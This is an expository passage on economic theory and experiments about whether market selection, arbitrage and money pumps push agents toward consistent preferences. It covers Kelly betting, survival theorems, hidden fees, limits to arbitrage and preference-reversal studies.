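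Suppose, for example, that a firm gains one unit in a good month and loses one in a bad month, that 60% of months are good, and that it pays out everything above ten units. It will eventually go bankrupt, because ten bad months in a row, though very unlikely at any given time, are certain to come. If it started with ten units and never paid a dividend, it would have a 98% chance of never going bankrupt, but its owners would get nothing. Dutta and Radner show that many policies between these extremes can attract investors and still give the firm some chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, after a long time practically all the survivors will be firms that did not maximize profits.

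A firm can fail even if it is perfectly coherent and gives its owners as much as it can, on average, by their own standards. Bankruptcy removes firms that run down their reserves, so it favours those that act as though survival mattered for its own sake, whether or not their owners would want that.

Another difficulty is that as firms of one kind grow, they change the prices of materials and products, so the most profitable method today may stop being so once many firms use it. Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) includes this effect in a model where firms reinvest their profits. Selection still favours profit maximizers in that only they can persist in a steady state. But the economy may never settle into one, and Blume and Easley conclude that inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones.

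Something similar may have happened in Japan. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) describes a study by Nishimura, Nakajima and Kiyota of Japanese firms between 1994 and 1998. During the banking crisis of 1996–97, firms that produced more from their inputs closed, while less efficient firms survived. One crisis is weak evidence about normal times, but it shows that firms can fail for reasons unrelated to how well they are run.

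Firms can also raise money from investors, and Friedman thought this would strengthen selection. If every investor had accurate beliefs and enough other investments to choose from, nobody would fund a badly run firm. If some investors are mistaken, the firm's survival depends on whether they keep enough wealth to go on funding it. So the argument about firms also depends on markets taking money away from mistaken investors.

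### How wealth compounds

Take a bettor who wins an even bet with probability 0.6 and stakes the same fraction *f* of current wealth in every round. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. After *n* rounds with *k* wins, starting wealth *W*₀ has become

*W*ₙ = *W*₀ × (1 + *f*)ᵏ × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The average growth rate per round is the logarithm of *W*ₙ/*W*₀ divided by *n*. In the long run the proportion of wins settles at 0.6, so the growth rate approaches

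*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

The average growth in log wealth is largest when its slope, 0.6/(1 + *f*) − 0.4/(1 − *f*), equals zero, which happens at *f* = 0.2. The bettor who stakes 20% therefore does best in the long run, with wealth growing about 2% a round. For any chance *p* of winning above one half, the best stake is 2*p* − 1. This is the Kelly rule for even bets, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956.

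Larger stakes raise the average outcome but make the typical outcome worse. With a stake of 40%, expected wealth rises by 8% a round, but the long-run growth rate is slightly below zero. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, rising by 20% a round. After ten rounds, expected wealth is about six times the starting amount, but this comes entirely from a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times as much. The other 99.4% of the time, the bettor has nothing, and anyone who keeps staking everything will eventually be ruined.

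All these bettors may be expected-utility maximizers. The one who stakes everything could have utility equal to wealth, while the Kelly bettor's utility is the logarithm of wealth. Being coherent does not protect the first bettor from ruin. A person who has never heard of utility but always stakes 20% out of habit will do exactly as well as someone who calculates the best stake every time.

### Traders who set each other's odds

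Kelly's bettor faces fixed odds, but in a market the traders' demand sets the odds. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) analyse a market in which either A or B happens in each period. Traders can buy tickets that pay 1 if A happens and tickets that pay 1 if B happens. They all have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, and each has a fixed belief about the probability of A. Each trader consumes a constant fraction of their wealth and divides the rest between the two tickets in proportion to the probabilities they assign to A and B. The price of an A ticket, divided by the combined price of an A ticket and a B ticket, then equals the traders' average belief about the probability of A, weighted by wealth.

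Suppose the true chance of A is 0.6. One trader believes this, while another, equally wealthy, believes it is 0.5. An A ticket then costs 0.55. If A happens, the accurate trader's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 54.5%, because that trader put 60% of the invested money on A tickets at 0.55 each. If B happens, the share falls to 44.4%. Over many periods the gains outweigh the losses, so the accurate trader's share approaches 100% and the price approaches 0.6.

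An observer who started out thinking the two beliefs equally likely to be right would get the same two numbers, 54.5% and 44.4%, from Bayes' rule. The market as a whole therefore updates as a Bayesian would, even though no trader changes their mind. But trading only moves wealth between beliefs that traders already hold, so if everybody is wrong, the wealth goes to whoever is least wrong and the price stays wrong.

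Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and then Blume and Easley (2006) in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved more general results for complete markets, meaning markets in which people can bet on every possible state of the world. When each period's outcome is independent of the others and total output stays within fixed limits, every trader has a survival index:

*s*ᵢ = ln βᵢ − Σ ρ(*s*) × ln[ρ(*s*)/ρᵢ(*s*)], summed over every state *s*

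Here βᵢ is trader *i*'s discount factor, the weight the trader gives to utility in the next period compared with utility now. The true probability of a state is ρ(*s*), and the trader's belief about it is ρᵢ(*s*). The sum is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth, which is zero if the beliefs are right and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

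A patient trader can therefore outlast a better informed one. Suppose the true chance is 0.6 and a trader believes it is 0.5. The relative entropy of that belief is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020. (A Kelly bettor who knows the true chance grows at this rate when the odds reflect a belief of 0.5.) If the mistaken trader's discount factor is 0.98, whose logarithm is about −0.020, the trader's index is −0.040. A trader who knows the true chance but has a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.051. If both have logarithmic utility, the mistaken trader's wealth roughly triples relative to the other's every hundred periods.

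The accurate trader prefers to consume early, does so, and has little left later. Unlike the victim of a money pump, this trader has not been cheated, and disappears from the market while following the plan they like best among those they can afford. The axioms of expected utility do not require patience, so the market is selecting between agents who are equally coherent.

In these complete markets, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. The apparent conflict with the Kelly rule comes from two differences in assumptions. The theorem assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, which rules out a bettor who would stake everything. It also lets traders choose how much to save, whereas Kelly's bettor chooses only the size of the stake.

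The shape of the utility function matters again if the economy keeps growing. In Blume and Easley's analysis, the survival index then has an extra term that depends on the growth rate and on how sharply the trader's utility function curves. If output grows 2% a period, a trader with logarithmic utility (a relative risk aversion of 1) who puts the chance at 0.5 will outlast an equally patient trader who knows the true chance but has a relative risk aversion of 3. A trader with a more sharply curved utility function saves less, because extra consumption in a richer future is worth less to them.

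Selection can also favour simpler models over more flexible ones. Among equally patient traders who use Bayes' rule and would all learn the truth eventually, those who have to estimate more parameters learn more slowly, and Blume and Easley show that this is enough to drive them out. With logarithmic utility, one extra parameter makes a trader's relative wealth shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of elapsed time.

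Massari (2014), in *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, obtains different results for a market with infinitely many small traders. One group consists of skilled traders who learn by Bayes' rule. In the other, each trader has a fixed belief about the probability of an event, and together these beliefs cover every possible probability. If everybody's relative risk aversion is below 1, the skilled group disappears whatever events occur, because most traders with fixed beliefs think prices are wrong and save more to bet on this. Those whose beliefs happen to fit events take over, so prices still become accurate even though the traders who learned have gone.

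### Markets that lack some bets

Complete markets protect accurate traders by letting them bet against mistaken ones. Where the right bet is unavailable, the mistaken trader can win. Blume and Easley give an example in which two traders buy an asset that doubles their money each period. Trader 1 knows this, while trader 2 is sure that it will triple. Neither can buy anything else, so trader 1 has no way to profit from trader 2's error. With the utility functions in the example, expecting a higher return makes a person save more. Trader 2 saves more and earns the true return on the extra savings. Trader 1's share of their combined wealth at date *t* is

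1/(1 + 1.5ᵗ⁻¹)

That is half at date 1, about 16% at date 5 and less than 3% at date 10. If trader 1 could sell tickets that paid out only when the asset tripled, trader 2 would keep buying them and losing. Blume and Easley have a more complicated version in which opening such markets makes the optimist vanish.

They admit the example is contrived, but similar results do not depend on its details. Beker and Chattopadhyay found that a patient trader with accurate beliefs could be driven out of a market with only money and one risky asset. One exception, noted by Blume and Easley, is Sandroni's finding that accurate traders with logarithmic utility have an advantage even in incomplete markets. In the simple case, such a trader saves the same fraction of wealth whatever return they expect, so an optimistic rival with the same utility function and discount factor would not save more.

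### Selection among agents who already maximize

Most of these theorems assume traders who already maximize expected utility. The traders differ in their beliefs, patience and tastes, and the market sorts them by those differences. Since none of them has circular preferences, these theorems cannot show that markets eliminate such preferences. Blume and Easley call the restriction to expected-utility maximizers unfortunate and say that it dominates the literature on survival.

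Coherence also constrains the traders in these models very little. Blume and Easley prove that any rule for turning past observations into probabilities for the next one could belong to a Bayesian with suitable prior beliefs. Someone who becomes more confident of rain after every dry day, and less confident after every wet one, may just have started with unusual beliefs about the weather, so their forecasts alone could never show that they were incoherent. Likewise, in a complete market with constant total output, the ticket prices could follow almost any pattern even if every trader maximized expected utility. To predict prices from rationality in this sense, economists have to add assumptions about what traders believe.

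In a 1992 model by Blume and Easley, traders compete using fixed rules for saving and investing, whether or not a rational person would choose those rules. The market favours the rule whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate. A trader who saves at the highest rate in the market and divides the savings according to the true probabilities will end up with all the wealth. This result seems to support Friedman only in part. The winner acts like an accurate, patient maximizer of logarithmic utility, but many other rational traders accumulate wealth more slowly and can lose to traders whose rules fit no rational preferences.

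In 2005 Amir, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé found an even simpler winning rule, which is to divide wealth among assets in proportion to their expected payoffs, ignoring current prices. When all investors save at the same rate and use rules that ignore prices, an investor who follows this rule drives out all the others unless one of them ends up investing in the same proportions as the whole market.

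Scott Condie's 2008 study comes closer to testing selection against agents who violate the axioms. Some people prefer known odds to unknown ones in ways that no single set of probabilities can explain. Condie models them as traders who consider many probability distributions and choose the portfolio whose worst expected utility across all of them is highest. They share a complete market with expected-utility maximizers with accurate beliefs. If total output never varies, the cautious traders can hold a riskless portfolio and survive for ever, but they don't affect prices in the long run.

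If total output does vary, somebody has to bear the risk. Cautious traders who avoid it miss the reward for bearing it and fall behind. Those who take on some of it behave like expected-utility maximizers with pessimistic beliefs, and the market drives them out as it would anyone else with those beliefs. This result assumes that the true distribution lies well within the range they consider. So violating the axioms can lead to ruin through poor investments, even if no one runs a money pump.

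The survival theorems assume that traders maximise the expected value of a discounted sum of utilities. Recursive preferences, which separate a person's dislike of risk from their willingness to wait, often cannot be written in that form. Jaroslav Borovička showed in 2020 that, under such preferences, a trader with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside a more accurate one, or even end up with nearly all the wealth, even when markets are complete.

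Researchers can use evolutionary game theory to study selection for optimizing itself. In its standard model, the replicator dynamics, each type spreads in proportion to how far it outperforms the average. Norman shows that the consumption shares of traders with logarithmic utility can follow the same dynamics. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992), some players inherit a fixed strategy, while others inherit the habit of choosing the best response to what everybody did last time. A dominated strategy is one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The optimizers need not drive out players who use one, because the best response to last period's play may be a poor choice once the population has changed.

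These markets do enforce one form of consistency. If a ticket on A and a ticket on B together cost more or less than an asset that always pays 1, somebody can make a riskless profit by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Blume and Easley observe that the two tickets will together cost the same as the asset whenever traders notice and take such opportunities, whether or not those traders maximize expected utility.

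## When arbitrage punishes inconsistency and when markets protect the inconsistent

Traders who profit from inconsistent prices can make a market's prices consistent while the people in it stay inconsistent. Nau and McCardle build a general account of rationality on this. They think people acquire their decision rules through imitation and adaptation, and that arbitrageurs exploit anyone whose rules lead to inconsistent prices. In such a market, they write, "rationality rubs off on the agent", so someone who has adapted to it will look like a careful maximizer without having calculated anything.

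### Consistency that belongs to the market

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains. Ann will buy one for 0.30 or less and sell one for 0.50 or more. Ben will buy at 0.40 and sell at 0.60. A stranger can sell a ticket to Ben for 0.40 and buy one from Ann for 0.50, so the gap between the market's two prices is half as wide as Ann's or Ben's. With enough traders whose views vary enough, the gap can close completely. The market then has an exact price for rain even though none of the traders does. Nau and McCardle conclude that a market's rationality is generally more complete than its members'.

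If Ben is willing to pay 0.55, the stranger can buy a ticket from Ann at 0.50, sell it to Ben and keep 0.05 whatever the weather. Ann and Ben are each coherent, and each is happy with the trade. Their prices are inconsistent only with each other, so an arbitrageur's profit does not show that any individual has inconsistent preferences.

Market prices can also replace some of a person's own judgments. Nau and McCardle describe a company that can pay for the right to put off an investment for a year. The right will be worth $67.68 if conditions turn out well and nothing if they turn out badly. A manager who thinks the two equally likely, and discounts at the 20% return that investors expect from similar risks, values it at $28.20. A share that costs $20 now will be worth $36 in good conditions and $12 in bad ones. Someone who borrows $31.33 at 8% and buys 2.82 of these shares will get the same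 payoffs, after repaying the loan, for $25.07 of their own money. Anybody who sold the manager the right for $28 could hedge by doing this and keep nearly $3 for certain. A manager who checks the share price can avoid that loss without estimating how likely good conditions are.

Nau and McCardle treat it as conventional wisdom that predation by arbitrageurs favours rational agents, but they do not model how this happens. A manager who never checks may overpay by $3, do the same next year, and remain just as inconsistent. His losses may instead mount up until the company fails or dismisses him, or he may notice the loss and change his method. The prediction that competition will make AI systems coherent therefore requires that losses from exploitation either remove inconsistent systems or change them.

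### How rival exploiters protect their victim

Competition can make a mistake harmless. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives the example of someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. They will pay the normal price, because sellers offer apples to everyone at that price. But if they think that only one farm's apples will work, the farmer can charge them a fortune.

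The same is true of inconsistent preferences. Laibson considers a consumer with present bias, who on any day gives all later days half the weight of the current one. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts she consumes on three successive days, her utility is

day 1: ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃)

day 2: ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃

On day 1 she cares equally about days 2 and 3. When day 2 comes, she cares about it twice as much as day 3. She is also naive, because on day 1 she expects to keep caring about both days equally.

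She starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. Suppose she can trade only with a monopolist, who offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead. She likes having days 2 and 3 evened out, and by her day-1 preferences the new bundle is just as good as the old one, so she accepts. On day 2 the monopolist offers 1.84 and 0.92 for her remaining 1.46 and 1.46. By her day-2 preferences this is also just as good, so she accepts again. She now has less for every day than she started with, and the monopolist has kept about 0.33 of her 6 units.

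If many arbitrageurs compete to trade with someone who keeps changing her mind, they offer better prices until she can trade a unit on one day for a unit on any other. She can then keep changing her mind without becoming poorer.

| | One monopolist | Competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

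Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. The result holds even if her tastes change over time, and whatever she believes about how she will behave later.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) assumes that consumers know current and future prices and that those prices stay fixed. It also assumes that preferences are time-separable, meaning that utility is a sum of separate terms for each day, and that each term rises with consumption, but by less and less. At fixed prices, every trade swaps things of equal value, so trading cannot change the total value of what a consumer holds. A bundle with less on every day would be worth less, so she could end up with one only by throwing something away, and with time-separable preferences she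 has no reason to do that.

Without separability, she may have a reason to discard some of what she has. Selden and Wei describe an example of Laibson and Yariv's in which a consumer cares on day 1 only about day 3, while on day 2 her utility is ln(*c*₁ + α*c*₂ + *c*₃) + *c*₂, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½ and prices are equal. If she reaches day 2 with 0.8 units, she will consume 0.6 and leave 0.2 for day 3. If she reaches it with only 0.5, she will leave all of it for day 3. If she foresees this on day 1, she does best to discard 0.3 units. Consuming them on day 1 would not help, because she would then leave less for day 3.

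Trading also has to be free for markets to protect inconsistent people. An earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) found that transaction costs make Dutch books plausible, but only against people who are wrong about their own future behaviour. The naive consumer in the table swaps half a unit from day 2 to day 3 and then swaps it back. With a fee of 0.01 a trade, she pays 0.02 to end up where she began. If she had foreseen the second swap, she would not have made the first.

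The theorem weakens a common argument based on money pumps. Laibson points out that economists complete it in two ways. Some say that exploited people go bankrupt and so stop mattering to the economy. Others say that ruinous series of trades are rare, so the preferences that would lead to them must be rare too. But competition would make those trades rare even if everybody had such preferences.

It may be hard to tell from her purchases that the consumer is inconsistent. Whatever the prices, she spends half her wealth on day 1, a third on day 2 and a sixth on day 3. A consistent agent with the utility function ln *c*₁ + ⅔ ln *c*₂ + ⅓ ln *c*₃ would do the same. Selden and Wei show that such a match exists for present-biased consumers with logarithmic utility over any number of periods, and for some other preferences. They note that these consumers are still vulnerable to someone who carefully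 chooses which trades to offer them. So an agent can act as if it were maximizing a consistent utility function at market prices and still lose to a monopolist. But Laibson and Yariv find that inconsistent preferences can produce market outcomes different in kind from those of consistent ones, and they work out how to test for this.

### Fair trades with bad results

A consumer who is protected from Dutch books can still end up worse off. Suppose the same consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, and trades in a competitive market. On day 1 she moves to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and on day 2 she moves to 3, 2 and 1. She has 6 units throughout, and nobody has made a profit from her. Yet on each of the three days she prefers the original bundle to the one she ends up with. On day 1, she values the extra half unit less than the half unit she loses on day 3. On day 2, her consumption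 is the same under both bundles, but she will have less on day 3. On day 3, she has half a unit less.

A consumer who knows that on day 2 she will divide whatever is left in the ratio of two to one can still do no better on day 1 than to take 3 units, so she gets the same result. She needs a contract that stops her from trading on day 2. Laibson explains why a market may not provide one. The contract would have to allow for unexpected events, and it would work only if nobody else were willing to help her undo it. She would also have to be fairly sure that signing it was not a mistake, and a naive consumer would not see the need for it.

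Lenders can offer binding contracts, but competition can lead them to design contracts around borrowers' mistakes, as Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka show in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*. In their model, a consumer repays a loan in two instalments. When the first falls due, she gives too little weight to the second. Suppose the interest rate is zero, repaying *x* in one period causes her *x*²/2 of hardship, and she gives the later payment half weight. A borrower who foresees that she will underweight the second instalment borrows 2 and commits to repaying 1 in each period. Her net benefit is 2 − ½ − ½ = 1.

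A borrower who overestimates her patience gets a different offer. She can borrow 3 and repay either 1.73 early and nothing late, or 1 early and 2 late. She signs expecting to choose the first option. When the time comes, the two options seem equally burdensome, so the slightest inducement makes her choose the second. Her net benefit is 3 − ½ − 2 = ½. The lender gets back exactly what it lent, so competition has removed all the profit, but she has borrowed too much and repaid it too late. A borrower who overestimated her patience only very slightly would make the same mistake with this contract.

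### What it takes to exploit an inconsistency

Unlike textbook arbitrage, real arbitrage usually requires capital and involves risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical contracts for future delivery of German government bonds, one trading at DM240,000 in London and the other at DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys the first, sells the second and puts down deposits of DM6,500. If both prices move to DM242,500, he makes DM5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, he has to pay DM5,000 at once. If he can't find the money, he must close his position at a loss, even though the contracts were mispriced.

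Arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money, which makes them more likely to have to sell before a mispricing corrects. Their investors cannot easily tell bad luck from bad judgement, so it makes sense for them to withdraw money after a loss. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, this makes arbitrage least effective when prices are furthest from where they should be. In one example, an asset is certain to be worth 1 in the end, but pessimistic traders have pushed its price down to 0.90, even though the arbitrage funds have invested all of their 0.20. If the pessimism deepens, losses and withdrawals shrink the funds to 0.16, and the price falls to 0.76. The funds are then selling, even though anyone who buys at that price and holds to the end is certain to make 31%.

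Shleifer and Vishny accept that investors with independent sources of money could step in, but they expect most of those who understand the market to have spent their money already. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes how arbitrageurs with little capital get around this problem. They work hard to find overvalued companies, then profitably correct the price by credibly revealing what they know.

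Traders with false beliefs can also make it dangerous to bet against them. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, model two assets that pay the same fixed dividend. One can always be exchanged for 1 unit of consumption. The other is in fixed supply, and its price depends partly on noise traders, who wrongly believe that they have special information about it. A rational investor who will have to sell next period knows that their opinions may become even more extreme by then. She therefore bets against them only cautiously, and the asset's average return includes compensation for a risk that the noise traders themselves have created. If noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of the asset and collect more of this compensation. Their expected return minus that of rational investors is

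ρ* − (1 + *r*)² × [(ρ*)² + σ²] / (2γμσ²)

Here ρ* is the amount by which noise traders overestimate the asset's future price on average, σ² is the variance of their error, *r* is the dividend, μ is noise traders' share of the market, and γ measures everyone's aversion to risk. The difference can be positive if noise traders are moderately optimistic. A larger σ² makes the subtracted term smaller, because rational investors are less willing to bet against noise traders when their opinions are more erratic.

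De Long and colleagues warn that a higher average return does not guarantee survival, since it could come from a small chance of great wealth and a large chance of poverty. They also examine what happens when new investors copy old ones, and find that the outcome depends on how the newcomers compare strategies. If newcomers copy whichever strategy has recently earned more, and noise traders are the only source of risk, they either take over the market or practically disappear. If dividends are uncertain too, some noise traders can be expected to remain. If newcomers instead compare how much utility each strategy gave, which takes risk into account, noise traders dwindle.

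In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues consider noise traders who misjudge risk but don't affect prices. These traders can earn more than rational investors who are equally averse to risk, and it can become almost certain that they will eventually hold a high share of all wealth. The Kelly rule suggests how this could happen. In the earlier betting example, a cautious investor who stakes 10% of her wealth each round grows it by about 1.5% a round, and falls behind one who underestimates the risk and so stakes the growth-maximizing 20%.

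These noise traders maximize expected utility given false beliefs, so at any one time they need not violate any axiom. But anyone trying to exploit an incoherent agent may face the same obstacles. If the agent's behaviour is erratic, or the profit is slow to arrive, a trader with limited capital may sensibly choose not to trade against it.

### Why exploiters leave mistakes uncorrected

Someone who profits from a mistake has little reason to point it out. Laibson's monopolist makes 0.33 units from the naive consumer, but would make nothing from one who started with the same bundle and foresaw her own change of mind. The monopolist would therefore lose its profit if it explained to the naive consumer how her preferences will change.

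Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* shows why a competitor can fail to win over a customer by explaining her mistakes instead of exploiting them. The customers in the paper overlook a hidden charge, which is an error about the world rather than a violation of the axioms, but anyone exploiting either kind of mistake faces a similar choice about whether to reveal it.

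In their example, a Hilton hotel room costs $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and room service when they book, and end up spending $20 on them. Supplying the extras costs the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the price of a room down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 for a room with free extras. Its advertisements promote this offer and teach Hilton's guests to avoid Hilton's extras, which takes $10 worth of effort. An educated guest can stay at Hilton for the equivalent of $90, so she has no reason to pay Transparent $100. The campaign harms Hilton and helps its guests, but Transparent gains nothing.

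Whether hotels can keep hiding the charge depends on how many guests overlook it. If 60% of guests are unaware, a hotel breaks even by charging $88 for the room. Unaware guests pay $108 in total, while careful guests pay $88 and go to $10 of trouble, which is still better for them than a hotel that openly charges $100 for everything. If only 40% are unaware, the room has to cost $92. Careful guests then face a total of $102, so the open hotel could attract them. Gabaix and Laibson prove that hotels can keep hiding the charge in equilibrium when the share of unaware customers is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which here is $10 divided by $20, or one half. Below that share, there is an equilibrium in which hotels reveal their charges and everyone pays $90 for the room and $10 for extras.

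Customers may still learn to avoid hidden fees on their own. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have been with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges. Gabaix and Laibson expect any particular hidden fee to fade over time, though another may replace it.

Experiments suggest that these mistakes raise sellers' revenue. Laibson describes a study by Brown, Hossain and Morgan, who ran 76 online auctions of iPods and varied the shipping fee. Each extra dollar of shipping raised the seller's total revenue by $1.13 when buyers saw the fee only at the checkout page, and by $0.66 when it appeared at the top of the auction page. Buyers who took full account of shipping would have lowered their bids by a dollar for each extra dollar of shipping, leaving total revenue unchanged.

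In the hotel example, competition at least returns the hidden profits to customers as a group through cheaper rooms. Heidhues and colleagues show that this doesn't always happen. If a bank makes a lot from hidden fees, competition should lead it to pay people to open accounts. But large payments would attract arbitrageurs, who don't want an account and will take the money while avoiding the fees. Banks therefore limit what they pay. If there are enough arbitrageurs, this limit lets banks keep some of the profit from their naive customers, which makes exploiting those customers more profitable.

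Adding competitors may not help much either. Laibson describes a model in which many firms sell identical products and each consumer misjudges the value of every product by a random amount. Consumers buy the product that seems to offer the most for its price, so a firm can charge extra to those who overrate its product. If the errors follow a bell curve, the markup with 100 firms is still 61% of the markup with 10 firms. It is 48% with 1,000 firms and 32% with a million.

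The result depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are spread evenly between fixed limits, the markup falls from 1.00 with 10 firms to 0.00001 with a million. With so many firms, several products will have errors close to the upper limit, so a consumer's favourite barely beats the runner-up. If the errors follow a bell curve, they have no upper limit, and the gap between the favourite and the runner-up shrinks very slowly. In both cases the markup is proportional to the size of the errors, so firms as a group earn more when their customers are more confused.

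Overcharging does not always drive its victims out of the market. An agent with a fixed stock of wealth that loses 5.6% of it each round, as Laibson's naive consumer does, will have about half left after twelve rounds. But an agent that receives 6 new units each round can lose 0.33 of them indefinitely. An exploiter who expects to trade with the same victim again also has a reason to keep the victim solvent.

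The people with the most reason to correct a mistake are those who lose from it. If an AI system spends its user's money inconsistently, the user loses money and the developer may lose customers. They could retrain the system, or just restrict what it can buy. Laibson describes a model of retirement saving, from work with Fadlon, in which the government and employers compensate for workers' mistakes without correcting them. Some workers plan rationally, some accept whatever savings rate their employer sets, and some spend everything they can. The government taxes workers to pay for pensions, and employers choose sensible default savings rates. Average consumption does not drop at retirement, just as if everyone had planned rationally, whatever the proportions of the three groups. The difference shows up only in individual accounts, where the workers who spent everything reach retirement with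 no savings they can draw on.

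## Experiments on whether exploitation makes people consistent

The model assumes that the naive consumer who trades with Laibson's monopolist never learns from her losses. To test whether real people learn, a few economists have taken money from them in the laboratory each time they were inconsistent. The experiments use an inconsistency called preference reversal, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down.

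### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- The P bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

The two bets have almost the same expected value, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the P bet but ask a higher price to sell the $ bet. When participants played for real, 32% of their decisions fitted this pattern and only 5% the opposite one. Carelessness alone would probably have produced a more even split.

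The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit this finding. They suspected people hadn't taken the earlier tasks seriously enough. But when participants chose the P bet, they put a higher price on the $ bet 56% of the time if they received a fixed fee and 70% of the time if they played for real money.

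Suppose someone chooses the P bet but prices it at $3 and the $ bet at $5. A trader sells them the $ bet for $5, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for $3. They now have no bets and $2 less. The pump can fail at the first trade, because experiments usually ask for the lowest price at which a person would sell. Someone who would sell the $ bet for no less than $5 might pay only $3 to buy it, and would then refuse to pay $5. Experimenters avoid this problem by making participants agree beforehand to any trade that fits their answers.

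Most people who reverse their preferences don't seem to have circular preferences. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of money that lay between their prices for the two bets. In 620 cases of reversal, only 10% of the choices were circular. In 66%, the person took the money over the $ bet, even though they had priced the bet higher. When people price a $ bet, they apparently start from the prize and adjust too little for the small chance of winning it. They could therefore escape the money pump by lowering their prices for $ bets, without changing which bet they would rather play.

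### What happened when experimenters took the money

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien published an early test in 1985, which Braga (2003) describes in detail in *Preference Reversal*. Participants chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve, then repeated both tasks. In one group, the experimenter ended each run by putting participants through a money pump once for every pair on which they had reversed. Nobody had warned them, and their losses came out of a $7 stake.

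| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, no arbitrage | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Reversals per person, arbitrage | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, no arbitrage | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, arbitrage | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Multiplying the number of reversals by their size gives roughly the amount an arbitrageur could take from each person. This amount fell by 64% in the arbitrage group, but also by 37% in the group that nobody exploited, so much of the improvement seems to come from practice.

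*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016), a review of research on how much inconsistency harms people, describes the same experiment differently. It reports that arbitrage reduced the cost of reversals by 39% but did not make them less frequent. The two accounts are compatible if the review compared the groups across both runs, because the arbitrage group started with more reversals and averaged slightly more overall. Braga's comparison of each group with its own earlier behaviour is better evidence of whether people learned.

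Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu's 1990 experiment made the lesson much more obvious. Their 83 participants saw one pair of bets at a time, said which they preferred and named a fair price for each. Anyone who reversed went through the money pump immediately and then faced the same pair again, until their answers agreed. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. By the third pair, 40 people had been through the pump at least once, and only one of them reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had never been through it.

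Participants learned fast, but they may not have learned much about their own preferences. They never played the bets, so, as Braga points out, it made no difference to them which bet they really liked. They could end the losses by always giving the higher price to the bet they chose, without thinking about the gambles at all. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's participants played out one of their decisions after each run, which gave them some reason to answer truthfully, and they improved far less.

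### How far the lesson carried

If exploitation makes people's preferences consistent, the improvement should also appear in tasks where nobody can exploit them. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren tested this in *Rationality spillovers* (2003) by giving participants one task with arbitrage and one without. In the task with arbitrage, a third of answers were preference reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds and was below 5% after the ninth. Participants also became more consistent in the other task, even when its lotteries were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear.

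People therefore learned more than to refuse a particular trade. But they stopped reversing mainly by lowering the price they put on the $ bet, and their choices between bets changed less. If Tversky and colleagues are right that this price was usually the mistake, lowering it is a real correction, though of only one habit.

In a 2007 experiment by Cherry and Shogren with 54 participants, all but two had stopped reversing after three rounds of arbitrage. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) note in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that participants who had been through the arbitrage also tended to offer less for other lotteries with a small chance of winning, even when they were not comparing those lotteries with anything. They seem to have learned to value long shots less in general. That would make a person more consistent if they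 had been overpricing such lotteries, but less consistent if their prices had been right.

Participants who only saw hypothetical examples of how a money pump works improved in much the same way as those who lost real money. Seeing the connection between the choice and the two prices may matter more than the loss.

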